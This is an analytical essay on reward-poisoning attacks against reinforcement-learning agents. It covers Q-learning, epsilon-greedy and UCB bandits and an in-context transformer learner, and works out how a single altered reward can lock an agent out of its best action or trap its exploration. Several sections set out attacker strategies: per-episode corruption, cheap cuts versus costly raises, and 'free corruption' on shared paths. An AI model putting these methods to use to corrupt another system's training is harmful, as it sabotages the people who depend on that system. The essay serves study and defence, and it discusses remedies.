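The contrast between the second and third rows illustrates a general result. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, studied step sizes of 1/t^ω. For ω between 1/2 and 1, they proved an upper bound on Q-learning's convergence time that is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). For the step size 1/t, their upper bound is exponential in 1/(1 − γ). They also gave a simple example in which the convergence time is exponential, so no proof could give a polynomial bound for this step size in general.

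Both kinds of growth are visible in the looping state. With a step size of 1/t, cutting the error by a factor F takes about F^(1/(1 − γ)) updates, so moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 turns 10^10 into 10^100. For slower-shrinking step sizes, *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* proves that T updates multiply the starting error by at most

exp( −(1 − γ)/(1 − ω) × (T^(1 − ω) − 1) )

for any ω between 0 and 1. Solving for T when ω = 1/2 gives a time of about (ln F / (2(1 − γ)))², so the same change in γ makes recovery roughly a hundred times longer. The bound makes no assumption about the noise in the readings, which may be arbitrary, so it also covers an attacker's.

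An exact loop, in which an action always leads back to its own state, is the extreme case. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) analyses an action that leads back with probability p, for which each update with a constant step size η multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − γp). If p is 1/2, γ is 0.9 and the value of the other destination is already right, the step size 1/n needs about 80 readings to reduce the error tenfold, compared with 15 billion for an exact loop.

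In the last row of the table, the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but more slowly by a factor of 1 − γ. This simple remedy, also from *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*, makes the product telescope, so the starting error falls as 1/(1 + (1 − γ)T).

### What fast forgetting costs

With a constant step size, old readings quickly lose influence because recent ones get a lot of weight, even when they add only noise. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* shows that, in a task built to be hard, the variance of the estimate stays above η/(96(1 − γ)²) however long training runs. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the typical error is at least 0.32.

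Practitioners often avoid this by starting with a large step size and lowering it linearly to zero by the end of training. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* (2026) proved that the starting error in Q-learning with this schedule shrinks exponentially in the number of updates, as it would with a constant step size. With a step size of 1/t^α, for α between 1/2 and 1, the known bound is exponential only in t^(1 − α). With the linear schedule, the error from noise also goes to zero, at a rate of n^(−1/4) for a run of n updates, but the designer has to fix n in advance.

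A false reading in the middle of training behaves differently from the initial errors that theorem covers. Suppose a run has 10,000 updates in the looping state, with γ = 0.9 and a step size that falls from 0.1 to almost zero. The error from an early false reading fades, and a false reading in the last few updates hardly matters because the step size is so small. A false reading does the most damage about 1,000 updates from the end, when the step size is 0.01 and the remaining updates remove only about 40% of the error. About 0.6% of δ is then left in the final estimate. With a constant step size of 0.1, a false final reading would leave 10% of δ.

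### The agent has to try the action again

All these counts are numbers of updates to the false entry, and Q-learning updates an entry only when the agent takes the corresponding action. If a false reading makes that action look bad, the agent may rarely take it again.

Suppose an agent with a step size of 0.1 has learned the values of two actions, 1 and 0.5, each of which ends the episode. A single corrupted reward of −9 for the better action lowers its estimated value to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. After k more tries with the correct reward, the estimate is 1 − 0.9^k, which first exceeds 0.5 at the seventh try. This would take seven steps if the agent chose that action every time, but it now prefers the other one. With epsilon-greedy exploration and an epsilon of 0.1, it takes the better action on 5% of steps, so seven tries take about 140 steps on average. With an epsilon of 0.01, they take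 about 1,400.

An equal error that overrates the worse action does far less harm. A reading of 10.5 for that action raises its estimate from 0.5 to 1.5, and seven true readings again restore the correct order. Because the agent now prefers the overrated action and takes it on 95% of steps, the correction takes only about seven steps. An attacker who can corrupt only one reading therefore does more harm by making the best action look bad. In a task with several steps, the agent may need several random choices in a row to get back to the best action, so the correction can take much longer.

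If this agent averages its readings, a single corrupted reading matters less as the agent gains experience. A reading of −9 on the n-th try of the better action lowers its average to 1 − 10/n, so from the twenty-first try onwards one such reading can't make that action look worse than the other.

Many learners also reduce epsilon over time, because a fixed epsilon keeps wasting the same share of steps. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) shrink it in proportion to 1/t, at a rate that depends on the gap. For two actions with a gap of 0.5 and their constant c set to 5, epsilon is 40/t. Suppose an agent with this schedule and a constant step size of 0.1 receives a false reward of −9 for the better action at step 10,000. By step T, it will have made an average of 20 × ln(T/10,000) random tries of that action, so it reaches the seven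 it needs to correct its estimate at about step 14,200. The delay is now 4,200 steps instead of 140, and if the false reward came at step 1,000,000 it would be about 420,000. The problem arises when a learner stays sensitive to new readings but has almost stopped exploring. Auer and colleagues' own rule avoids it by averaging its readings.

### Lockout under optimistic exploration

Optimistic exploration is supposed to prevent an agent from neglecting an action it knows little about. In its simplest setting, the multi-armed bandit, there is one state and each action is called an arm. Auer and colleagues' rule, UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound), tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest score:

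average reading + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. The bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing, so the agent always returns to it in the end. But ln t grows very slowly.

Suppose the better arm is worth 1, its rival is worth 0.5, and the first reading from the better arm is −5. Its score is −5 + √(2 ln t). The rival soon has so many readings that its bonus is negligible, so the agent goes back to the better arm only when √(2 ln t) reaches 5.5. That happens at

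t = exp(5.5²/2), or about 3.7 million rounds

The agent goes almost the whole delay without trying the arm, and loses about 1.85 million in reward during that time. When it tries the arm again, it receives a true reward of 1, which raises the arm's average to −2 and its score to about 1.9. The arm has the highest score from then on. An epsilon-greedy agent that averages its readings, with epsilon fixed at 0.1, would need 12 more tries of the arm to recover from the same false reading, or about 240 steps.

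An attacker can greatly prolong the lockout by making the false reading only a little lower. A first reading of −4 would keep the arm out for about 25,000 rounds, and −6 for about 1.5 billion. The lockout lasts a million rounds if the first reading is 5.3 below the rival's value, and a trillion if it is 7.4 below.

None of this contradicts the guarantee for UCB1, which holds only if every reading lies between 0 and 1 and has the right expected value. Under those conditions, Auer and colleagues proved that the expected number of times UCB1 picks a worse arm in t rounds is at most 8 ln t / gap² plus a small constant. With a gap of 0.5, that is fewer than 490 times in 3.7 million rounds.

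*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attack that exploits this weakness when the attacker knows the number of rounds T in advance. The attacker lowers the first reading of every arm but one by an amount that grows as √(log T), and with high probability the learner never picks those arms again. Zuo's learner has a larger bonus, 3σ√(ln t / n), where σ measures the noise. With σ = 1, it would return to the arm that read −5 after only about 75 rounds, so the attacker has to make a larger initial change. Zuo also proved that the same attack on an epsilon-greedy learner whose epsilon shrinks as 1/t needs a total change of order log T, because the learner's random tries keep producing true readings that the attacker has to offset. In a simulation from *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018), an attacker made one large change near the start and little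 after that, and a UCB learner picked the worse of two arms in all but two of ten million rounds. Without the attack, it picked that arm 156 times.

The same thing can happen by bad luck. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that when a learner's expected regret is as low as theory allows, the probability that its regret exceeds x falls only roughly as 1/x for many families of reward distributions. The most likely cause of a very large regret is that the best arm gives low rewards in its first few tries. The paper also shows that more exploration makes very large regret less likely. If the learner doubles its exploration, the probability falls roughly as 1/x² or faster, but the learner spends more time on worse arms in ordinary runs. In the example above, changing 2 ln t to 4 ln t shortens the lockout from 3.7 million rounds to about 2,600.

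The 1/x result depends on a technical condition on the possible reward distributions. Panda and Agrawal (2026) show in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* that the class of all distributions on a bounded range doesn't meet this condition, so very large regrets may be rarer for that class.

Knowing the range of possible rewards also helps against deliberate corruption. If the agent knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and clips every reading to fit, the −5 becomes 0. In the fifth round, the better arm's score is then √(2 ln 5) = 1.79 and the rival's is 0.5 + √(2 ln 5 / 3) = 1.54, so the agent tries the better arm again.

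### A false reward in a model that learns from its context

Some models learn from rewards without changing their parameters. They choose each action based on a list of their past actions and the resulting rewards. A false reward stays in that list, but Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* that, for one simple model, the false reward's influence on the model's actions fades.

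The model is a single layer of linear self-attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that language models use to relate different parts of their input. Yu and colleagues pretrained it to imitate a bandit algorithm that scores each arm based on its total reward and number of tries. The algorithm multiplies the scores by c/t, where c is a constant, then turns them into probabilities and mixes in a fixed share of random choices.

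The theorem compares two runs with the same random draws, where the reward at round s is off by δ in one of them. At a later round t, the expected difference between the two runs' action probabilities is at most

constant × (|δ|/s) × (t/s)^−(1 − b)

If b is below 1, this goes to zero. The number b grows with c, the number of arms, the size of the rewards and the noise, and it falls as the share of random choices rises. It plays the same part as γ in the looping state, where the error fed back through the agent's own estimate. Here, the false reward changes which arms the model picks, and those choices change the rewards it reads later.

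Besides b < 1, the theorem assumes that the pretraining data contain enough variety in tasks and enough random choices, relative to the noise in the rewards. It also assumes that the model has the parameters that would be ideal with unlimited pretraining data, and that only one reward is false. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* deals with attackers who keep corrupting rewards while the model is in use, and proposes a different training procedure as the remedy.

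Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on 256 bandit tasks with five arms, raising one reward by 1 at round 2. The difference between the runs rose briefly, then declined steadily until the test ended at round 10. Their values of b were between 0.12 and 0.21, so the bound falls only to about a quarter of its starting size over those rounds. It would reach a tenth of its starting size between rounds 28 and 37.

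These values of b are so low partly because 80% of the model's choices were random. Cutting that share alone to 10% in the formula multiplies b by 4.5, which gives values between 0.56 and 0.96. The bound then falls tenfold once t is about 180 times s for the lowest b, and about 10^23 times s for the highest. The model might recover much sooner than the bound requires, but with so little random exploration the theorem no longer guarantees recovery within any practical time. Yu and colleagues also don't claim that the large language models in their other experiments follow this algorithm, so the theorem doesn't show how long a false reward would influence those models.

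## When one altered reward stops the agent from exploring

A permanent change below the flip threshold doesn't change which policy is best, but it narrows the gap between that policy and its rival. The delay calculated earlier was based only on this smaller gap and assumed that the agent keeps trying both policies. But the agent uses its estimates to choose where to go, so a false reward also affects which true rewards it finds. A change that barely narrows the gap can therefore delay learning by millions of steps.

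Two example corridors, worked out here, show how one altered reward can stop the agent from exploring. Each has five states in a row. Moving forward from the fifth state reaches the goal and earns a reward of 1. Every other true reward is 0. The agent starts in the first state with all its Q-values at zero and breaks ties between Q-values at random. The discount factor is 0.99 and epsilon is 0.1, so when one of two actions has a lower Q-value, the agent takes it 5% of the time.

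### A corridor where the agent can stop

In the first corridor, the agent can choose "forward" or "stop" in each state, and stopping ends the episode. Until the agent has reached the goal once, all its Q-values are zero and it chooses at random. It goes forward five times in a row with probability (1/2)^5 = 1/32, so the first success takes 32 episodes on average.

Now a fixed attacker adds 0.001 to the reward for stopping in the first state. Once the agent has stopped there, stopping looks better than going forward, which has never earned anything. The agent then goes forward from the first state only 5% of the time. Its choices in the other four states remain random, because stopping there still earns nothing and no action leads back to the first state. The chance of success per episode is now

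0.05 × (1/2)^4 = 1/320

and the expected wait is 320 episodes. (Counted from the very first episode it is 303, since the agent may reach the goal before it ever stops in the first state.)

One success doesn't complete the learning, because Q-learning carries the goal's value back one state at a time. With a step size of 1, which suits a task without randomness, the expected waits for the five updates are 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 episodes without the attack, or 62 in total. With the false reward, they are 320, 160, 80, 40 and 20, or 620 in total. The expected time to the first success and the expected total are therefore both 10 times as long under the attack.

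Going forward from the first state is worth 0.99^4 = 0.961, so the attack narrows the gap only from 0.961 to 0.960. Under the gap-squared rule, learning would slow by only 0.2%. Any positive false reward makes the agent prefer stopping, though the reward would have to exceed 0.961 to change the best policy. Cutting the reward for the first forward step by 0.001 would work just as well, since going forward would then look worse than stopping.

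### A corridor where the agent can turn back

The second corridor offers "forward" and "back", and the agent keeps walking until it reaches the goal. Going back from the first state leaves it where it is. Let p be the chance of a forward step, and h_k the expected number of steps the agent needs to get from state k to the next one. If it steps back, it has to regain the lost ground first, so

h_1 = 1/p

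h_k = 1/p + ((1 − p)/p) × h_(k−1)

Without an attack, p is 1/2 and the five waits are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, which add up to 30.

The attacker now adds 0.001 to the reward for going back from the first state. This time the false value spreads. The second state leads back to the first, the third leads back to the second, and so on, so "back" comes to look better in all five states. Every forward step is then exploratory, with p = 0.05, and each wait is more than 19 times as long as the one before:

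20 + 400 + 7,620 + 144,800 + 2,751,220 = 2,904,060 steps

Walking to the goal is still the best policy. It is worth 0.961, while an agent that stays at the near end forever collects 0.001 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1. Staying would become the better policy only if it paid more than 0.0096 per step, almost ten times the attacker's change.

The figure of 2.9 million assumes that the false value has already reached all five states. An agent that starts with an empty table has a five-in-six chance of finding the goal before that happens, because both actions in a new state are tied at first. Across all runs, its expected time to first reach the goal is about 540,000 steps. The goal's value must then propagate back to the first state, which takes about 160,000 more steps if the false value has spread everywhere.

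### Counting exploratory actions in a row

The two attacks add the same amount to one reward entry in the first state. They differ in how many exploratory actions in a row the agent needs to reach the goal: one in the first corridor and five in the second. With A actions to choose from, an agent with tied Q-values picks the right one with probability 1/A. If a false reward has made another action look better, that probability drops to ε/A. Each exploratory action the agent now needs therefore makes success about 1/ε times rarer, and if it needs k of them in a row,

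slowdown ≈ (1/ε)^k

For the first corridor this gives 10, which is the exact ratio. For the second it gives 100,000, compared with a true ratio of 2,904,060/30, or about 97,000. The next table shows how strongly the delay in the second corridor depends on epsilon.

| Epsilon | Chance of a forward step | Expected steps to the goal | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 15% | About 10,100 | About 340 |
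| 0.1 | 5% | About 2.9 million | About 97,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | About 317 billion | About 11 billion |

An attacker therefore does most harm by raising a reward that the agent can easily get back to from anywhere and that lies far from the true goal. (Needing many exploratory actions can also hold up an attacker who wants to force a policy, which is why attacks that ignore the agent's progress can take exponentially long.)

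In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) proved bounds on how many episodes an epsilon-greedy agent spends on a wrong policy. They compare three grids with the same layout and the same best policy, a 13-step walk to a goal worth 1. In the first, only the goal gives a reward, and the agent needs a number of episodes exponential in the length of the walk. In the second, there are also small rewards every k steps along the route. The number of episodes spent on a wrong policy then grows at most as (A/ε)^k, because the agent only has to find the next small reward. In the third, the small rewards lead into a corner away from the goal, where the agent gets stuck and again needs exponentially many episodes.

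The third grid contains several distracting rewards instead of one, and the learner in the proofs refits its estimates to all past data before each episode instead of making single Q-learning updates, but the same reasoning applies. To abandon a wrong policy, the agent only needs to find a better one nearby, not the best one. A false reward does the most damage when there is no better policy nearby. Dann and colleagues also constructed tasks for which this learner's bound cannot be improved, apart from logarithmic factors and the length of the episode.

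### When the agent would have been slow anyway

Long corridors are hard for epsilon-greedy agents even without an attacker. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) credits Whitehead with proving in 1991 that the expected learning time of epsilon-greedy Q-learning grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates this with a "combination lock" in which, as in the first corridor, one action moves the agent along and the other ends its progress. If the lock takes H correct moves, the agent needs at least on the order of 2^H episodes. Jin and colleagues point out that if all Q-values start at zero, Q-learning changes none of them until the agent happens to choose the whole correct sequence.

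How much a false reward slows learning depends on how the agent breaks ties between Q-values. If the agent in the first corridor always chose "stop" in a tie, it would need five exploratory steps in a row from the start, which would take 20^5 = 3.2 million episodes. A false reward for stopping would then cause no extra delay. The tenfold slowdown occurs because the agent breaks ties at random.

Agents with neural networks may also recover from a false reward more easily than a table-based calculation suggests. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) reports that an epsilon-greedy agent solved a chain in which the same action was right in every state. A network that learns to prefer this action in a few states tends to prefer it in the rest. To remove this advantage, the paper's main experiments use chains in which the correct action varies at random from state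 to state. Generalisation could also strengthen the effect of a false reward by making "back" look good in states the agent has never visited.

### Agents caught in experiments

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, measured this effect in a 5 × 5 grid. The goal gives a reward of 10, each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and two pits end the episode with a penalty of 10. Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to 5. The best policy was still to walk eight steps to the goal, which was worth 6.38 from the start, compared with about 4.0 for the four-step walk to a pit. The pit reward would have had to exceed 7.774 for the pit to become the better choice. Yet Q-learning with an epsilon of 0.3 learned to head for a pit in all ten runs, and every training episode ended in one.

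The edit covered both pits, so it altered more than one reward entry, and the runs lasted only 600 episodes. Because the change was below the threshold, this is a delay rather than derailment, though perhaps an extremely long one. When Jueng raised the pit reward to 20, above the threshold, the agents again headed for a pit, but they had correctly learned the best policy for the altered rewards. Telling the two cases apart requires calculating the best policy, and Jueng admits to first misreading the trapped agents as evidence of a badly chosen reward.

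Agents can also settle on a smaller reward when no reward has been altered. In *Reward Inflation* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues trained Q-learning agents for 2 million steps on a slippery 8 × 8 grid, with a goal worth 0.25 near the start and one worth 1 in the far corner. Epsilon fell steadily from 1 to 0.01. When it reached its minimum halfway through training, 6 of 32 agents ended up reaching the small goal more often than the large one, but none did when it fell throughout training.

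More exploration helped less when Lee and colleagues gave recent rewards extra weight by multiplying rewards by a factor that grew during training. When the factor grew by 50% every 100,000 steps, 94% of agents were trapped under the faster decline in epsilon and 59% under the slower one.

Majadas and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their agents' policies held up better against corrupted rewards when the agents explored less. One possible explanation is that the corruption started after the agents had learned a working policy, when random actions can do little except disturb it. An agent in the first corridor that already knows the value of going forward is 0.961 won't stop for a reward of 0.001. Exploring less can therefore protect a learned policy, even though it makes an agent that is still searching easier to trap.

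### How rare rewards slow learning

In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) derived how learning slows when the agent seldom hits a reward. Their agent chooses a sequence of velocities in a D-dimensional space, and the sum of its moves determines where it ends up. Its reward is a bell-shaped peak around a target, minus a small penalty for speed. A narrower peak makes the reward sparser. The agent explores through random noise of a fixed size.

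The agent learns by REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. With a very small learning rate and very many episodes, chance variations average out and learning follows a differential equation. Take a target that stays in one place, and let d be the distance from the agent's average endpoint to the target, measured in units that combine the width of the peak with the spread of the noise. If the cost of speed is negligible, E = d² changes at a rate proportional to

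−E × exp(−E/2)

The exponential factor comes from the probability of hitting the target. Close to the target, this factor is near 1 and the error shrinks quickly. Far away, the agent almost never earns a reward, and the learning time grows roughly as exp(d²/2)/d², where d is the distance from the target. Starting six units away instead of four makes learning take nearly 9,000 times as long.

The number of time steps in an episode has no effect on this slowdown. Only the sum of the moves counts in the model, and Vastola and Rajan scale the starting policy so that extra time steps don't spread the endpoints further and make the target harder to hit. Length matters so much in the corridors because each extra state makes the reward harder to reach. In both settings, learning is slow because the agent rarely reaches the reward.

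A curriculum, which adjusts a task's difficulty to the agent's current ability, removes the exponential dependence on distance. Vastola and Rajan widen the noise when the agent is far from the target and narrow it as the agent approaches, which keeps the exponential factor from becoming tiny. Learning time then grows only as d³, so starting six units away instead of four takes about three times as long. However, the ideal noise points along the line from the agent's endpoint to the target, so setting it requires knowing where the target is. Learning time still grows exponentially with D.

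A similar effect can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose the target moves, and the agent observes features that help predict where it will be. If these features vary greatly between episodes, the agent's weights on them at first move away from their best values, which scatters its endpoints and makes hits more frequent. In the limit of very large variation, the learning time again grows as d³.

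The penalty on speed acts much like a small reward for staying put, although the model contains no attacker. At six units, the target's pull on the agent is multiplied by exp(−18), or about one 66-millionth, so even a tiny penalty can outweigh it. The formulas above assume that this penalty is negligible, and Vastola and Rajan warn that their curriculum may otherwise leave the agent stuck at a false optimum.

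### Ways out of the trap

Raising epsilon is the simplest remedy, but an agent with an epsilon of 1 acts at random and earns little reward throughout training. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, proposed an alternative that needs little extra computation. The agent repeats each exploratory action for a random number of steps, so one exploratory choice can carry it through the whole corridor. If each exploratory action in the second corridor lasts between one and ten steps, all equally likely, the agent reaches the goal in about 45 steps instead of 2.9 million, with epsilon still at 0.1. The method suits the corridor because the same action is right in every state, and it would not help in a combination lock whose correct action changes from state to state.

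Optimism also works. Suppose the agent in the second corridor starts with every Q-value at 1, uses a step size of 1 and never acts at random. Each untried action then looks better than anything it has experienced, so it reaches the goal on its fifteenth step despite the false reward, even if it tries "back" first in every new state. But the designer has to know roughly how large rewards can be, and one very low reading can cause lockout in optimistic learners that add bonuses. Optimism is also hard to apply to large tasks. According to Dann and colleagues, the known methods with worst-case guarantees for general estimators, such as neural networks, need either difficult optimisation or sampling from intricate distributions.

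A third approach, for neural networks, is to keep several sets of estimates. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) trained a network with ten outputs, each giving its own Q-values. The agent picks one output at random for each episode and follows it throughout. If that output happens to overrate going forward, the agent keeps trying to go forward instead of taking isolated random steps. Osband and colleagues report that their program ran about 20% slower than DQN, the standard neural-network version of Q-learning. They also suggest that epsilon-greedy agents can manage many Atari games because small rewards there always lead in the right direction, and that such agents would be hopeless if they received a small reward for dying.

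They tested their method on a chain much like the second corridor, with a small reward at the near end and a large one at the far end. Of the methods they compared, only theirs performed well on long chains. But in later experiments in *Provable and Practical* (2023), where the two rewards were 0.001 and 1, their method's performance dropped quickly as the chain grew. A newer method, which learns with deliberately noisy updates, kept performing well.

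*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a grid in which each step towards the goal carried a tiny penalty. There too, separate sets of estimates did not scale to large problems until each had a fixed random function added to it. The estimates must keep differing for places the agent hasn't reached, because if they all come to rate the near end highest, choosing among them no longer produces exploration.

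*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2023) argues that a curriculum can make special exploration methods unnecessary. In the second corridor, a trainer could place the agent in the fifth state and return it there after each step until it goes forward, which takes 20 tries on average. The trainer could then do the same in the fourth state, and so on back to the first. With a step size of 1, this takes about 100 steps in total, because the five waits add up instead of multiplying. The trainer must know where the goal is and be able to start the agent in any state.

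Dabney and colleagues cite evidence that some methods designed for hard exploration problems do significantly worse than epsilon-greedy on other problems. They also describe complex methods as more brittle and harder to reproduce.

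## An attacker who chooses a different reward each episode

A per-episode attacker can still falsify only one reward entry in each episode, but it can choose that entry based on what the agent is doing. A change that would only delay learning if made by a fixed attacker can therefore prevent learning altogether.

### Half the change can be enough

In the two-route example, the best route earns 0.2 more per episode than the other. A fixed attacker has to cut the best route's reward by 0.2, or raise the other route's by 0.2, to make the two look equal. A per-episode attacker can cut the best route's reward in episodes when the agent takes it and raise the other route's reward in episodes when the agent takes that one. Each episode contains only one false reward, but the agent compares averages from different episodes, so the apparent gap shrinks by twice the change and the flip threshold falls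 from 0.2 to 0.1.

The gap-squared rule, under which learning time grows as 1/gap², gives these slowdowns:

| Change | Apparent gap, fixed attacker | Slowdown | Apparent gap, per-episode attacker | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 0.12 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.09 | 0.11 | 3.3 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 4 | 0 | Infinite |

The table assumes that the attacker always knows which route the agent is about to take. This is realistic for an optimistic learner such as UCB1, which makes no random choices, so anyone who knows its history can work out its next move. If the agent instead chooses at random each time, an attacker who must pick which reward to change before the episode starts gains nothing over one who changes the same reward every episode. Suppose the attacker lowers the best route's reward in a share q of the episodes and raises the rival's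 in the rest. The best route's average then falls by q times the change and the rival's rises by (1 − q) times the change, so the gap between them shrinks by the size of one change, as it would under a fixed attacker.

An epsilon-greedy agent falls in between. With an epsilon of 0.1, it takes its currently preferred route 95% of the time. If it has preferred each route for half of training, an attacker who always names the preferred route has falsified 95% of the readings from each. The gap then shrinks by 1.9 times the change, and the threshold is 0.105. But if the agent has preferred the best route from the start, its readings from the rival all come from random tries that the attacker failed to predict, and the threshold returns to 0.2. An attacker who sees the whole episode before choosing which reward to falsify doesn't have to guess which route the agent will take.

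### Cutting is cheap and raising is expensive

In a bandit problem each round contains only one reward, so an attacker allowed one false reward per round can corrupt every reward. Results about attacks on bandits therefore apply to per-episode attackers in one-step tasks, if the attacker sees the agent's choice first and is allowed to make large enough changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* gave the first such attacks on epsilon-greedy and UCB learners. Its attacker doesn't know any arm's mean reward and tries to make the agent pick a particular inferior arm.

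The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged. Whenever the agent tries another arm, the attacker lowers the observed reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's, with a safety margin for uncertainty in the averages. Against an epsilon-greedy learner whose epsilon shrinks as 1/t, the corruption level C grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the agent tries the other arms less and less often. In a simulation with two arms and a gap of 0.1, the agent picked the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds with the attack, compared with 6 without it.

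The paper also considers a cruder attacker who cuts the reward of every arm except the target by the same amount. This attack succeeds if and only if the cut exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm. With two arms, that gap is the fixed attacker's flip threshold. Raising the target arm's reward instead would require altering rewards in nearly every round.

Halving the threshold makes C large again. With a gap of 0.2, an attacker limited to changes of 0.11 can't reverse the order just by lowering the better action's reward. It must also keep raising the rival's reward, and because the agent now takes the rival most of the time, C grows in proportion to the number of episodes. An attacker with a small Δ can therefore do as much harm as one with a large Δ, but it has to corrupt far more rewards.

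Later attacks need less knowledge of the learner or the task. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, describe one that requires only the rate at which the learner's regret grows. They proved that no attack with only this information can succeed with a total change that grows more slowly than theirs. For tasks with several steps, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues constructed an attacker that starts without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities. It first uses false rewards to steer the agent onto the target policy, then uses the data this produces to estimate how heavily it must penalise the alternatives. Against one family of optimistic learners, and if a long list of conditions holds, C grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4) over T episodes.

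### Rewards that never occur in the same episode

The example of the two routes generalizes to any set of entries where no episode can contain more than one of them. An attacker who always falsifies whichever one comes up stays within the limit of one entry per episode, yet the agent never sees a true reading from any of them. The effect is the same as if a fixed attacker had permanently altered the whole set.

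The delivery robot's low-road and crossing rewards form such a set because each ends the episode. If the attacker raises the low-road reward by c and cuts the crossing reward by c, the low road appears to be worth 0.6 + c and the high road 0.9 − 0.9c. The low road appears better once c exceeds 0.3/1.9, or about 0.158. A fixed attacker needs 0.30 if it corrupts only the low-road reward and 0.33 if it corrupts only the crossing reward.

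All the rewards at one time step are another example, in tasks where each state can occur only at a particular step. An attacker who controls a whole step can change every choice at that step. It can also influence every earlier choice, because earlier choices determine which of the false rewards the agent can reach, but not later ones. If the agent chooses among ten roads, a per-episode attacker can put it on the fifth-best road by cutting the rewards of the four better ones, because the agent takes only one road per episode. A fixed attacker can't make all four cuts, so it would have to raise the fifth-best road's reward in almost every episode.

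Control over a set of rewards can also make exploration far harder. In the corridor where the agent can stop, a fixed attacker who added 0.001 to the reward for stopping in the first state made the agent ten times slower, but the agent still chose between its two actions with equal probability in the other four states.

Every unsuccessful episode in this corridor ends with exactly one stop. An attacker who can wait to see where the agent stops can add 0.001 there, whichever state it is. Once the agent has stopped in every state, stopping looks best in all of them, and the chance of reaching the goal is

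0.05^5 = 1/3,200,000 per episode

compared with 1/320 under the fixed attacker and 1/32 with no attack.

An agent that starts with an empty table may reach the goal before it has stopped in all five states. But it stops with probability 1/2 the first time it visits a state, so the chance that it stops on its first visit to all five is at least 1/32. The expected wait from the start is therefore at least 3,200,000/32 = 100,000 episodes, compared with 303 for the fixed attacker. The size of the change is 0.001 in both cases.

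### When routes share a stretch of road

The closest published model to a per-episode attacker is in Li and Yablon's *Adversarial Attacks Against Online Learning Agents*, a student project from MIT PRIMES, a research programme for school students. The paper represents the task as a graph. In each episode the agent picks a complete path and receives the sum of the rewards on its edges. Each time the agent travels a path, the attacker has probability p of being able to change the path's rewards, by at most δ in total, so the average change per traversal is at most pδ. The agent averages the rewards it observes for each edge.

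Li and Yablon argue that the attacker should put the whole change on a single edge. The effect of splitting it is a weighted average of the effects of putting all of it on each edge, and an average can't exceed its largest member. The best edge is usually the one on the fewest paths. If the agent samples all paths equally and an edge lies on h of them, a change made only when the agent takes one particular path affects one in h of that edge's readings, so it moves the edge's average by only pδ/h.

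Their worked graph has three paths from a starting point A. One goes directly to C and earns 12. The other two go through B, which earns 2, and then to D for another 1 or to E for another 4, for totals of 3 and 6. The attacker wants the agent to choose the path to D, the worst of the three. The value of pδ is 4.

| Path the agent travels | What the attacker changes | Effect on the edge's average |
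|---|---|---|
| A to C | Cuts A–C by 4 | 12 becomes 8 |
| A to B to D | Raises B–D by 4 | 1 becomes 5 |
| A to B to E | Raises A–B by 4 | 2 becomes 4 |

The first two changes aren't enough, because they leave the path to D looking worth 7 and the path to C worth 8. The third change raises A–B on trips to E. Half of the readings for A–B come from those trips, so its average rises by 2. The path to D now appears to be worth 9, and the other two 8 each. Li and Yablon call this third change free corruption because it uses episodes in which the agent takes neither of the paths the attacker wants to swap.

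Shared stretches can therefore bring the flip threshold below half the gap. Here, the path to E is the nearest rival to the best path and trails it by 6, so a fixed attacker needs a change of 6 to make it overtake. Lowering the best path's reward and raising the rival's reduces the required change to 3. Also using the trips to D to raise A–B reduces it to 6/2.5 = 2.4.

The extra push fades once the agent stops sampling all paths equally. Suppose it has travelled each path 30 times and then becomes epsilon-greedy, taking the path to D in 90% of episodes and the others in 5% each. Most of its new readings for A–B come from trips to D, when the attacker raises B–D instead. After 80 more episodes, only 34 of its 136 readings for A–B are false, and they raise the edge's average by 1 instead of 2. The path to D then looks worth 8, no more than the path to C, and from then on the agent mostly takes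 the best path.

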